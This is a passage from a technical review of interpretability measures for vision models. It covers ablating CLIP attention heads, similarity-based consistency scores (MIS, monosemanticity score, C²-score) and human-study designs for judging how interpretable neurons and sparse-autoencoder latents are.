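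| Oxford-pets | 3.41 / 1.11 | 0.50 / 1.15 | 3.60 / 0.83 | 17.31 / 15.98 | −0.25 / −0.29 | −2.02 / −3.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 11.25 / 2.77 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 24.36 / 2.58 | 12.70 / 10.53 | 2.25 / 1.20 | 11.36 / 0.87 |
| ImageNet-R | 14.62 / 4.64 | 2.46 / 1.59 | 21.85 / 2.53 | 14.24 / 8.83 | 1.31 / 0.90 | 4.90 / 0.18 |

Removing the high-scoring heads left accuracy lower than removing the low-scoring ones in 37 of the 42 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The main exception is CIFAR-10, where removing the low-scoring heads reduced accuracy more in three of the six models. On the pet photographs, removing either group slightly improved the accuracy of both large models. In tests on three video collections, where CLIP had to find the video that matched a description, removing the high-scoring heads again reduced performance much more than removing low-scoring or random ones.

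The high-scoring group is larger than the low-scoring group in every model, so one would expect removing it to lower accuracy more even if the score meant nothing. In the large LAION model, for example, 21 heads have a score of 5 and only three have a score of 0 or 1. The researchers tried two controls. In one, they left the high-scoring heads in place and removed the same number of random heads instead. Accuracy fell only slightly, averaged over five random selections. In the other, which Madasu and colleagues describe on the project page, they removed equal numbers of high- and low-scoring heads and tested the models on CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Country-211. Removing the high-scoring heads still lowered accuracy substantially more. The second control left out CIFAR-10, where removing the low-scoring heads had often lowered accuracy more, but together the two controls make it unlikely that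 group size explains the overall result.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If we divide each accuracy loss in the table by the number of heads removed, the loss per head is higher for the high-scoring group in 30 of the 40 comparisons where accuracy fell. This is only a guide, because losses don't add up evenly. If two heads do the same job, removing one may not reduce accuracy at all, while removing both may reduce it a lot.

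The position of the heads is harder to rule out as an explanation. A head in the last layer acts directly on the final image vector, while the effect of an earlier head also depends on what later layers do with its output. In the two B-16 models, which had some of the largest losses, 12 of the 23 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, compared with one of the ten low-scoring heads. Neither control is described as matching heads by layer. In the smallest OpenAI model, however, half the heads in each group are in the last layer, and removing the high-scoring heads still caused a larger loss per head on all seven collections, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was tiny. Layer position therefore probably explains some of the gap in the B-16 models but not the whole gap in every model.

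The method of removing heads can also affect the results. Setting a head's output to zero removes both the information that differs between images and the constant amount the head adds to every image vector. Losing that constant can make the vector unlike any that CLIP produced in training, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the head detects. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided this by replacing a head's output with its average. Repeating the CCS experiments this way, with heads matched by layer, would give a better estimate of how much accuracy depends on what the heads detect.

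Even with better controls, these tests would measure only causal importance, which is separate from interpretability. Importance and a high CCS could also occur together for a reason unrelated to human understanding. A strong output may raise a head's score by giving TEXTSPAN a clearer signal to match with phrases, and removing a strong output also does more damage.

Removing high-scoring heads also lowered a measure of social bias. Madasu and colleagues had CLIP match pictures of people to 104 occupations and calculated how far one race or gender was over-represented among the best matches. For the FairFace portraits, pruning reduced this figure in 11 of 12 comparisons, most clearly for race in the B-16 model trained on OpenAI's data, where it fell from 64.6 to 55.6. They conclude that high-scoring heads are the main contributors to bias. But the published comparison does not include results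 for removing low-scoring or random heads, so other heads might have contributed just as much.

The best evidence for the labels comes from removing heads for a single concept. In a B-16 model, removing the high-scoring location heads cut accuracy on Country-211 from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. We can tell from the starting accuracy that this is the version trained on OpenAI's data, for which the appendix lists only one top-scoring "Locations" head. If that was the only head removed, it accounts for 8.7 of the 12.1 points that the model lost when all ten high-scoring heads were removed. The unrelated heads also had high scores, so a general tendency for high-scoring heads to be important cannot explain the difference, and the label "Locations" evidently describes at least part of what the head does.

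A similar test with objects gave a weaker result. Removing object heads from a B-32 model lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 86.0%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.0% and removing colour heads lowered it to 87.2%. The OpenAI-trained B-32 model has three top-scoring object heads, two location heads and one colour head. If this was the model tested, much of the difference could come from the number of heads removed. The starting accuracy is also more than ten points higher than that of either B-32 model in the main results, which suggests that the set-up was different.

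The location result makes sense given how CLIP classifies images. The image vector is a sum over heads, so each head contributes separately to the comparison with every country's sentence. TEXTSPAN chose place names for this head because the head's output varies strongly along the directions of those names. Those directions are close to the ones that separate one country's sentence from another's, so removing the head takes away much of what CLIP uses to tell countries apart. The experiment confirms that the phrases capture something the head does, which agreement between judges could not have shown. It doesn't test whether a person who reads "Locations" would know which photographs activate the head most.

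It also does not show that the score adds anything to the label. The same B-16 model has two more heads labelled "Locations", one with a score of 3 and one with a score of 0 or 1. A direct test would be to remove each of the three heads separately and measure the loss on Country-211. A much larger loss for the head that scored 5 would be a first sign that consistency helps to identify heads whose labels can be trusted. If the losses were similar for all three, the label alone would have been enough.

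## Scoring a component from the images it responds to

The CCS is based on phrases. For neurons, channels and latents, researchers more often compare the images that activate the component. The resulting scores look alike, but small choices about which images to compare and what counts as similar can change what a high score means.

### Overlap with outlined concepts

The best-known early method is Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It relies on photographs in which people have already outlined objects, parts and materials. Since a channel has a response at every position in an image, one can mark the positions where the response is strong and see how well they match the outlines for each concept:

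overlap(*k*, *C*) = |*A*ₖ ∩ *L*_C| / |*A*ₖ ∪ *L*_C|

Here *A*ₖ is the set of positions where channel *k* responds strongly, and *L*_C is the set of positions inside the outlines for concept *C*. The channel gets the name of the concept with the largest overlap. This is the measure that separated "pet" from "animal" in the six-picture example, applied to image regions.

The method can only find concepts that somebody has outlined. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues) compared the concepts its model had learned with PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of object parts. Some of the concepts, such as a ship's mast, grass and a helmet, had no outline. Others were finer than the annotation, such as the windows of a minivan and the blaze on a dog's face.

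A difference in size between the annotated outline and the region a component responds to lowers their overlap, even when the component is perfectly consistent. Suppose a latent responds to every van window and to nothing else, but the annotators outlined only whole vans. If the windows fill a fifth of the outline, the overlap is 0.2. A second latent that responds to a random fifth of the van's body would get the same score. If the annotators outlined nothing relevant to the concept, the overlap is at or near 0, however clear the concept is to a person.

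### Similarity among the top images

One way around the annotations is to compare the images with each other. Klindt and colleagues did this with their interpretability index. For a direction *u* in a layer's activation space, they take the *M* images with the highest activation and calculate

II(*u*) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

where both sums run from 1 to *M*, and *M* is 5. A single neuron is the special case in which *u* points along that neuron's axis.

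They describe the index as an average over pairs, but the printed formula divides by the number of images, *M*, and includes each image's similarity to itself. If that self-similarity is 1, the formula gives 1 plus four times the average over the real pairs. This doesn't affect the ranking of components as long as *M* stays the same, but it leaves the values without an obvious scale. The published averages, in arbitrary units, are about −0.016 for directions found by clustering and −0.019 for the best sparse autoencoder, so a reader can tell which is higher but not whether either is good.

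The choice of similarity measure matters more. Klindt and colleagues tried three:

- The first compares the average colour of two images.
- The second is LPIPS, which runs both images through an image classifier and compares the responses in several of its layers.
- The third gives a pair 1 if both images have the same class label and 0 if they don't.

A neuron whose five top images show a red car, a red truck, a red bird, a red ship and a red aeroplane would score very well on colour but 0 on every pair of labels. A neuron that responds to cats of every colour would score poorly on colour and very well on labels. If the top images for the neuron that fires for cars and cats were three cars and two cats, four of the ten pairs would have matching labels. So there are three indices, each testing for a different kind of concept. Klindt and colleagues mostly used LPIPS and concentrated on an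 early layer, because LPIPS agreed best with people's answers there.

The index also uses only a neuron's top five images. If those all show dogs, the index would be the same whether the next five hundred show dogs or many different things.

### Giving a similarity model the human test

Klindt and colleagues also applied a similarity measure to the test in which people predict which of two new images will activate a unit more. The prediction was the new image closest to any one of nine strongly activating images. Accuracy was often at or near the maximum, so it could not separate good units from very good ones, and the researchers preferred the index.

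The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids much of this problem by replacing right and wrong answers with probabilities. Each task has nine strongly activating images *E*₊, nine weakly activating images *E*₋, and two new images, of which *q*₊ activates the unit strongly and *q*₋ weakly. The score then takes four steps:

1. For each new image *q* and each set *E*, average the similarity between *q* and the nine images in the set. Call the result *s*(*q*, *E*).
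2. Calculate how much closer each new image is to the strong set than to the weak one: Δ₊ = *s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋) and Δ₋ = *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₋).
3. Turn the difference into the probability of a correct choice, *p* = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).
4. Average *p* over 20 tasks for the same unit.

The similarities come from DreamSim, a combination of several vision networks fine-tuned on human judgments of which images look alike. The constant α sets how confident the choices are. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted α on 5% of the units for which they had human scores and report a value of 0.16.

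That value doesn't fit the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ can't exceed 4. Multiplying by 0.16 would therefore cap the probability at about 0.65, yet the paper reports units with an average score of 0.99. The results make sense if the difference is divided by 0.16 instead. For example, suppose the strong image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while the weak image has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.4. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5 and a probability of 0.92, while multiplying gives a probability of 0.52, close to chance. Anyone who recomputes the score should follow the published code.

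Averaging the similarities in the first step counts against polysemantic units. Suppose the nine strong images for the cars-and-cats neuron are five cars and four cats, two cars have a similarity of 0.8, and a car and a cat have 0.2. A new photograph of a car then has an average similarity of 0.53 to the strong set, compared with 0.8 for a neuron that responds only to cars. Klindt and colleagues used the closest match instead in their version of the test, which would give 0.8 for both neurons.

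The MIS uses more images than the interpretability index, but still only those with the highest and lowest activations. For 20 tasks, it uses the top 200 and bottom 200 images from the ImageNet training set. The 180 most extreme images in each group serve as examples and the other 20 as new images. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so each group is less than 0.02% of it. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme new images, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

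A unit can have a high MIS without responding to a concept that anyone would name. In a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the average unit scored above chance before any training, and the researchers noticed that these units depended strongly on colour. If the images that most activate a unit are largely blue and those that least activate it are largely brown, a similarity model can match new images correctly by colour alone. A person could too, so the score isn't wrong if interpretability means prediction, but it isn't evidence that the unit responds to a meaningful object or scene.

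### Weighting every image by its activation

Any fixed number of top images suits some components better than others, because one may respond to a single breed of dog and another to animals in general. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, avoid this choice by using every image in the probe set. They first rescale a component's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

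*ã*ₙ = (*a*ₙ − min *a*) / (max *a* − min *a*)

The monosemanticity score is then the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by the product of the two rescaled activations:

MS = Σₙ<ₘ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ *s*ₙₘ / Σₙ<ₘ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ

The similarity *s*ₙₘ is the cosine between the vectors that a separate image model produces for the two images. Pach and colleagues mainly use DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. A pair of images gets a weight of 1 if both activate the component fully, and 0.01 if both activate it at a tenth of the maximum.

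This works well for a sparse autoencoder's latents, which are inactive on most images, because those images get a rescaled activation of 0 and add nothing to the sum. But an ordinary neuron's activation varies around some middle value, so a typical image might end up near 0.5 after rescaling, and nearly every pair of images in the probe set counts toward the sum.

The 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set form about 1.25 billion pairs. If the typical rescaled activation is 0.5, the average pair has a weight of about 0.25. The top 16 images form only 120 pairs, each with a weight close to 1, so they contribute roughly one part in 2.6 million of the total weight. The score would therefore hardly change even if all 16 showed the same parrot.

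The published results fit this explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports in its appendix that the original neurons in five places in a large CLIP model had an average score of 0.0135. The standard deviation was 0.0004 or less, and the best and worst scores both round to 0.01. The score is probably close to the average similarity of any two images in the probe set, whichever neuron is scored, because these neurons are unlikely to all be equally incoherent.

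Pach and colleagues contrast these neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders, the best of which score between 0.57 and 1. Part of that gap must arise because the latents are sparse, so their scores depend mostly on a few images. The neurons may well be less coherent too, since the paper shows an original neuron whose top images range from mobile phones to rulers, but we can't tell from the score how much less. A fairer comparison would apply the same cut-off to both, for instance by counting only the 1% of images that activate each component most strongly.

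Using all the pairs is also slow, although the formula has a shortcut. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, showed that three running totals are enough. If *h*ₙ is the image model's vector for image *n*, scaled to length 1, the totals are

*U* = Σ *ã*ₙ, *V* = Σ *ã*ₙ², *W* = Σ *ã*ₙ *h*ₙ

The squared length of *W* contains every pair twice, plus a term *ã*ₙ² for each image paired with itself. Subtracting *V* removes those extra terms, and the same works for *U*², so

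MS = (‖*W*‖² − *V*) / (*U*² − *V*)

The faster calculation gives exactly the same score as the original method. For 50,000 images, it took 0.9 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with almost 19 minutes for the original.

That is fast enough to calculate the score at every training step and reward the network for raising it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with such a reward. For one type of autoencoder on CLIP features, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.51, while the share of the original variation that the autoencoder could reconstruct barely changed (from 0.786 to 0.781). They also report that a latent's images more often belonged to a single class, which is useful evidence because the class labels are independent of the similarity model. The rise in the score is weaker evidence because the training directly rewarded it.

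One of their examples shows that a latent can score well while responding to a messy set of images, even when the score counts every image. In an autoencoder trained without the reward, one latent responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but its weaker activations included sports and food. It still ranked 426th among several thousand latents. With the reward, the same latent responded to bears at all activation strengths, yet its rank fell to 592nd, presumably because other latents had improved more.

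### Comparing only the active regions

All the similarity scores so far compare whole images. A latent that responds to helmets may have a cyclist on a road and a player on a sports field among its top images, and a similarity model could give these two images a low similarity score even though both contain a helmet. *FaCT* therefore introduces the C²-score, which compares the parts of the images that activate the component.

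It needs two things for each component *k* and image *I*. One is the activation *S*(*k*, *I*), scaled so that the values for all images add up to 1. The other is an attribution map, which gives each pixel its share of responsibility for the activation, again adding up to 1. DINOv2 then supplies a feature vector for every pixel, with the help of a second model that sharpens its coarse output. The average of these vectors, weighted by the attribution map, describes what the component responds to in that image:

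*e*(*k*, *I*) = Σ (attribution of each pixel) × (feature vector of that pixel)

The component's consistency is the weighted similarity of these vectors over all pairs of different images:

Consistency(*k*) = Σ_{*I* ≠ *J*} *S*(*k*, *I*) *S*(*k*, *J*) cos(*e*(*k*, *I*), *e*(*k*, *J*))

The C²-score of a set of concepts is their average consistency minus the consistency of a random concept, which gives every image a random attribution map.

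The score is only as reliable as the attribution maps. In the FaCT model, the maps add up exactly to the activation because the network is built from layers that guarantee this. For ordinary networks, researchers have to use approximate maps. A poor map would mix background into the comparison, which could lower the score of a consistent component.

To illustrate the consistency formula, suppose a component is active on three images with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cosine similarity is 0.9 between the first and second images, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.1 between the second and third.

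| Pair | Product of weights | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| First and third | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Second and third | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.31 | | 0.221 |

The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the consistency is 2 × 0.221 = 0.442. This is about 71% of the maximum, 2 × 0.31 = 0.62, which the component would get if all three regions had identical vectors. In general, the maximum is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, here 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04).

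The ceiling is below 1 because the formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself, while the weights still add up to 1 over all images. If *n* images have equal weights, the ceiling is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.80 for five images, 0.90 for ten and 0.99 for 100. A concept that is active on identical regions in five images therefore gets the same consistency as a concept spread over 100 images with an average cosine of 0.81. Uneven weights lower the ceiling further. If one image has 80% of the weight and four others have 5% each, the ceiling is 0.35.

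Parchami-Araghi and colleagues limit the problem by discarding concepts that are active on fewer than five images. They score each remaining concept on the strongest 5% of its activating images, with a minimum of ten, or on all of them if there are fewer than ten. This rule puts rare concepts at a second disadvantage, because a concept active on 10,000 images is scored on its 500 strongest, while one active on eight images is scored on all eight, including the weakest.

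Dividing the consistency by its ceiling removes the first disadvantage. In the example, this gives 0.442 / 0.62 = 0.71, the weighted average of the three cosines. The monosemanticity score already divides by the total weight, so it would also be 0.71 if the rescaled activations had the same proportions and DINOv2 gave the same cosines.

But a score without this ceiling can be very high by accident. If a latent is active on only two images and they are near-duplicates, its monosemanticity score is close to 1. This may explain a result in the appendix to the earlier version of Pach and colleagues' paper. For one type of autoencoder on CLIP's final layer, making it 64 times wider raised the best score from 0.57 to 1.00 and lowered the worst from 0.01 to −0.10, while the average barely changed (0.12 and 0.13). Having 64 times as many latents would produce more extreme scores in any case, and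 latents that are active on only a few images would add to the effect. Reporting the number of active images with each score would help readers judge whether a high score is due to chance.

### Dependence on the probe set

Any component will seem more consistent if the probe set contains only dogs, because two photographs of dogs resemble each other more than a photograph of a dog resembles one of a bridge. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured this effect with their random concept. Its consistency was 0.0005 over all of ImageNet, but averaged 0.40 over the 1,000 classes when they used the images of one class at a time.

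A raw consistency of 0.45 is therefore far above what a random concept would get over all of ImageNet, but only 0.05 above the average random concept within a single class. Random consistency varied between classes with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so 0.45 could be below the random average for a class whose photographs are unusually alike.

This matters when researchers compare methods, because some methods find a separate set of concepts for each class and others find concepts shared by all classes. Without a correction, class-specific concepts would start with an advantage of 0.40. Subtracting the random baseline removes this advantage but also lowers the highest score these concepts can get. After the subtraction, a class-specific concept whose regions all had identical vectors would score about 0.60, while a shared one could score almost 1.

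The other scores have their own baselines. If similarity is measured by class labels, two random images match 10% of the time in CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, and about 0.1% of the time in ImageNet, which has 1,000. The MIS has a baseline of 0.5, the score from guessing, but the difficulty of its task still depends on the images available. If the probe set contained only dogs, the images that activate a dog detector strongly and those that activate it weakly would all show dogs, and the task would require telling them apart by breed or pose.

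### Dependence on the similarity model

Changing the similarity model can shift every score. The appendix to the earlier version of Pach and colleagues' paper gives monosemanticity scores for the same components with two similarity models. The original neurons averaged about 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The latents of one autoencoder on CLIP's final layer averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with the smaller CLIP model. A score of 0.48 is therefore average for an original neuron when CLIP measures similarity, but about twice the average for the autoencoder's latents when DINOv2 does.

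Most of this difference comes from the baseline. CLIP's vectors for different photographs evidently point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. If we subtract the original neurons' average from the latents' score and divide by 1 minus that average, the results are 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, which are much closer together. Subtracting the probe set's average vector before calculating the cosines would also help. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this for the C²-score after they noticed that their sharpened features gave unrelated images a background similarity.

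Correcting for the baseline doesn't remove differences between models in which images they rate as similar. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their analysis with LPIPS instead of DreamSim, the averages for whole models still agreed very closely with the human results, but the correlation for single units fell from 0.80 to about 0.5. The choice of similarity model may therefore matter much more for judging which of two neurons is clearer than for comparing whole networks.

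The score can also be circular when the similarity model is related to the model under study. If CLIP has learned to treat two kinds of image as the same, a CLIP latent may respond to both, and another CLIP model may score them as similar, even though a person might see two unrelated subjects. Using DINOv2 for the comparison makes this less likely, though both models could still group images that people would consider unrelated.

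### Applying the scores to attention heads

All of these scores require a single activation value per image or position, but an attention head produces a vector. Zimmermann and colleagues included vision transformers in their large comparison, but they scored single units of the linear layers inside the attention heads. A head contains many such units, and an average over them wouldn't show whether the head as a whole has a theme.

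The simplest solution is to choose a direction *u*, such as that of one of the head's TEXTSPAN phrases, and use the product *u* · *c*(*x*). The interpretability index and the MIS then work as they do for neurons, and a head with five phrases has five scores. The opposite direction, −*u*, has different top images, so it needs its own score.

The monosemanticity score needs more care because a head's products with a phrase will usually vary around a middle value, as an ordinary neuron's activations do. The score would therefore probably be close to the baseline for every head. Setting all but the strongest products to zero should fix this, but it brings back a cut-off. The C²-score also needs an attribution map. Since a head adds up information from the patches, one can split the product into a contribution from each patch and keep the positive ones.

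One could also score a head without choosing a direction, by weighting each pair of images by how similar the head's two output vectors are. A high score would mean that the head produces similar outputs for images that the similarity model also scores as similar. The similarity model would have to capture the kind of feature the head specialises in. A model that responds mainly to objects might give CLIP's colour heads low scores, even though people could recognise the theme at once.

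The table compares the scores as their developers define them. The last column lists what each score would need before it could be used on a head.

| Score | Input | Similarity model | Activation range used | Labels needed | Needed for a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (Network Dissection) | Activation maps and outlined concepts | None | Positions with strong responses | Outlines for every concept | A direction and a map over patches |
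| Interpretability index (Klindt and colleagues) | Top images | Colour, LPIPS or class labels | The 5 strongest images | Only for the version with class labels | A direction |
| Machine Interpretability Score (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 20 tasks with strong, weak and new images | DreamSim | The 200 strongest and 200 weakest images | No concept labels, but some human scores to set α | A direction |
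| Monosemanticity score (Pach and colleagues) | All probe images and their activations | Mainly DINOv2 | The whole range, weighted by activation | None | A direction and probably a cut-off |
| C²-score (*FaCT*) | Images, activations and attribution maps | DINOv2 features of the active regions | The strongest 5% of activating images, with a minimum of 10 where available | None | A direction and a map over patches |

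## Measuring how well people interpret a component

To test whether an automatic score tracks human understanding, researchers must measure that understanding. The table lists the main designs for doing this and the sense of "interpretable" each one captures.

| Design | What participants see | What they do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Images that activate the component strongly and weakly | Pick which of two new images activates it more | Prediction |
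| Pointing | Top images with heat maps | Click where the component responds in a new image | Prediction of location |
| Free naming | Top images, often with heat maps | Describe the component in their own words | Agreement between people |
| Clarity rating | Top images or similar material | Say whether the component is interpretable | Perceived clarity |
| Judging a description | A phrase and a set of images | Select the images that fit the phrase | Whether the phrase matches the component |
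| Simulation | Examples or an explanation | Estimate activations on new images | Prediction in finer detail |

### Choosing between two images

The best-established design is the forced-choice task, which Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021 and Zimmermann and colleagues scaled up in 2023. The screen shows nine strong images on one side, nine weak ones on the other, and two new images, one strong and one weak, in the middle. The MIS copies this layout. The participant picks the new image that belongs with the strong set and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. A participant who guesses would be right 50% of the time on average.

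The researchers took the images from the same extremes of ImageNet's training set that the MIS later used. To keep the tasks equally hard, they split the 180 strong examples into nine bands and drew one image from each band for every task. They chose the weak examples in the same way. Thirty people answered for each unit, and the unit's score is the share who chose correctly. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback could help them learn the task but not any particular unit, because nobody saw the same unit twice.

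The study recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 99%. Each worker did at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five catch trials with obvious answers. The researchers discarded a session if the worker got fewer than four catch trials right, took less than 135 seconds or more than 2,500 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed every check. Another 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part. The catch trials alone would have been a weak filter, since a person who guesses gets at least four out of five right about 19% of the time.

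Thirty responses give only a rough score for a single unit. If people choose correctly 80% of the time, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. High scores are also hard to tell apart, because a unit that people get right 95% of the time has about a one in five chance of scoring 30 out of 30, the same score as a unit they always get right.

### What the 2023 study found

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, picking a layer first and then a unit within it.

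When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest architectures in the study, scored lower than GoogLeNet, though most differences between models were not statistically significant. ImageNet classification accuracy varied far more, from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate models were not more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice. They found no practically relevant difference between any of the nine models, whatever their size or training data.

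The two CLIP models were the only ones whose later-layer units were clearly easier to interpret than their earlier-layer units. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. This matters for the CCS because all the scored heads are in the last four layers. If heads follow the same pattern as units, comparisons between heads should account for layer.

The study also tested synthetic images made by feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. These images helped people less than photographs did in every model where the researchers tried them. A unit's score therefore depends on the examples as well as on the unit. The scores from the two kinds of example were only moderately correlated in a few models and hardly at all in others.

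The score depends even more on which new images people choose between. The researchers repeated the test on a ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. The original images were among the top 200 out of 1.28 million, while an image at the 99th percentile ranks around 12,800th. That is a large change in rank, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a small change in difficulty. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones. A high score in the original task is therefore good evidence that people can recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but much weaker evidence that they understand the rest of its behaviour.

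The experiments cost about $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released the data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) so that others could develop automatic measures without recruiting people. IMI contains the images that participants saw and each choice, confidence rating and reaction time, including rejected responses, which are marked. The researchers also tried two simple predictors, the contrast within a unit's activation map and the sparseness of its activations. Neither had a meaningful relationship with how well people understood the unit.

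IMI later supplied the human scores for the MIS. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a similar task to compare neurons with directions from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. They found that testing only neurons can hide differences between models, because some models represent more concepts per neuron than others.

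### Succeeding by elimination

In the forced-choice task, a participant can choose the right image without knowing what activates the unit. If the weak examples all show cornfields and one of the new images shows corn, the participant can pick the other one by elimination.

To measure how much the weak examples help, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept them but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about the unit. If people relied only on the strong examples, accuracy should have dropped to chance (50%). It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

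The original scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, since the transformer is now further above its baseline. But the result depends on how one corrects for elimination. Suppose a participant either recognises the answer from the strong examples or falls back on elimination. If *a* is the accuracy in the full task and *b* the accuracy in the control, the share of answers that people recognise is

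*g* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This gives 0.23 / 0.40 ≈ 0.58 for the ResNet-50 and 0.264 / 0.464 ≈ 0.57 for the transformer, so the two models score about the same. The control shows that the task's real baseline can be well above 50% and varies between models, which makes a three-point gap in the raw scores meaningless.

Answering by elimination can still reflect some understanding of a unit, because a person who knows what the unit does not respond to can predict some of its behaviour. But a researcher would be wrong to treat the score as evidence that people know what the unit detects.

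### Pointing to where a component responds

Colin and colleagues asked participants to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected a sparse-autoencoder latent to respond. Participants first saw nine top images for the latent, heat maps of where it responds in them, and a synthetic image. This task replaced the choice between two images, so participants could not answer by ruling out the wrong image.

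A second heat map, which participants don't see, determines the score. Let *p* be the share of pixels in the new photograph with a weaker response than the clicked one, and *p*_μ the share with a response below the photograph's average. The score is

- 0.5 × *p* / *p*_μ if *p* is less than *p*_μ
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ) otherwise

Suppose a latent responds in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels have a below-average response. A click on a pixel with a stronger response than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one with a stronger response than 40% scores 0.25.

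A click on a spot with an average response scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. But random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5 × *p*_μ on average, which is 0.35 in this example and would be 0.5 only if half the pixels were below average. The formula therefore slightly penalises latents that respond in a small area.

A larger concern is that people who have no idea what the latent responds to will probably click on the main object rather than at random. The researchers chose latents that mattered for classifying particular photographs, so the main object will often be the right place to click. A control in which the examples come from a different latent would show how well this strategy works.

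The study tested latents from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many later uses. Of about 440 participants, 377 passed the checks, which required them to get at least four of six practice trials and all four catch trials right and to finish in a normal time. Many latents had only a few responses, because the researchers wanted reliable averages for models rather than for single latents.

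The table gives the results for pointing and for the naming test in the next section. The second column comes from rescoring the same clicks with a different heat-map method. SigLIP is similar to CLIP, and the DINO models are trained on images without labels or captions.

| Model | Pointing | Pointing, second heat map | Plausibility of names | Agreement between names | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
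| ViT-S, labelled images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are harder to interpret than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. The difference is clear for DINOv2 and SigLIP. For DINOv3 and CLIP, the gap in pointing is about six percentage points with the original heat maps but less than two points with the second method.

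Models whose latents respond in small areas did better at pointing, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models, and their latents also had more plausible names. In the 2023 study, by contrast, units with more concentrated activation maps were no easier to interpret. The first result compares averages for six models, while the second compares single units in a different task, so a predictor of human performance in one test may not carry over to another.

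### Naming a component without prompts

In a naming test, participants describe what they think a component responds to, and the researchers measure how similar the descriptions are. This measures interpretability as agreement between participants. Colin and colleagues ran such a test on about 300 latents per model and collected roughly three descriptions of each latent. Participants saw the same material as in the pointing test, wrote one sentence, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

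To measure agreement, the researchers turned each description into a vector with a language model and averaged the cosine similarities between descriptions of the same latent. Even unrelated descriptions of pictures usually have some similarity, so the scores need a baseline, which could come from comparing descriptions of different latents. With only three people per latent, one odd answer changes two of the three pairs, so the agreement score for a single latent is very rough.

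People can agree on the wrong name. If all nine top images show dogs wearing collars, three participants may write "dogs" even though the latent responds to the collars. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured plausibility, which is how well a description matches, according to CLIP, small crops around the places where the latent responds most strongly. For one latent, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" fit the full images equally well, but the more specific description fits the crops better.

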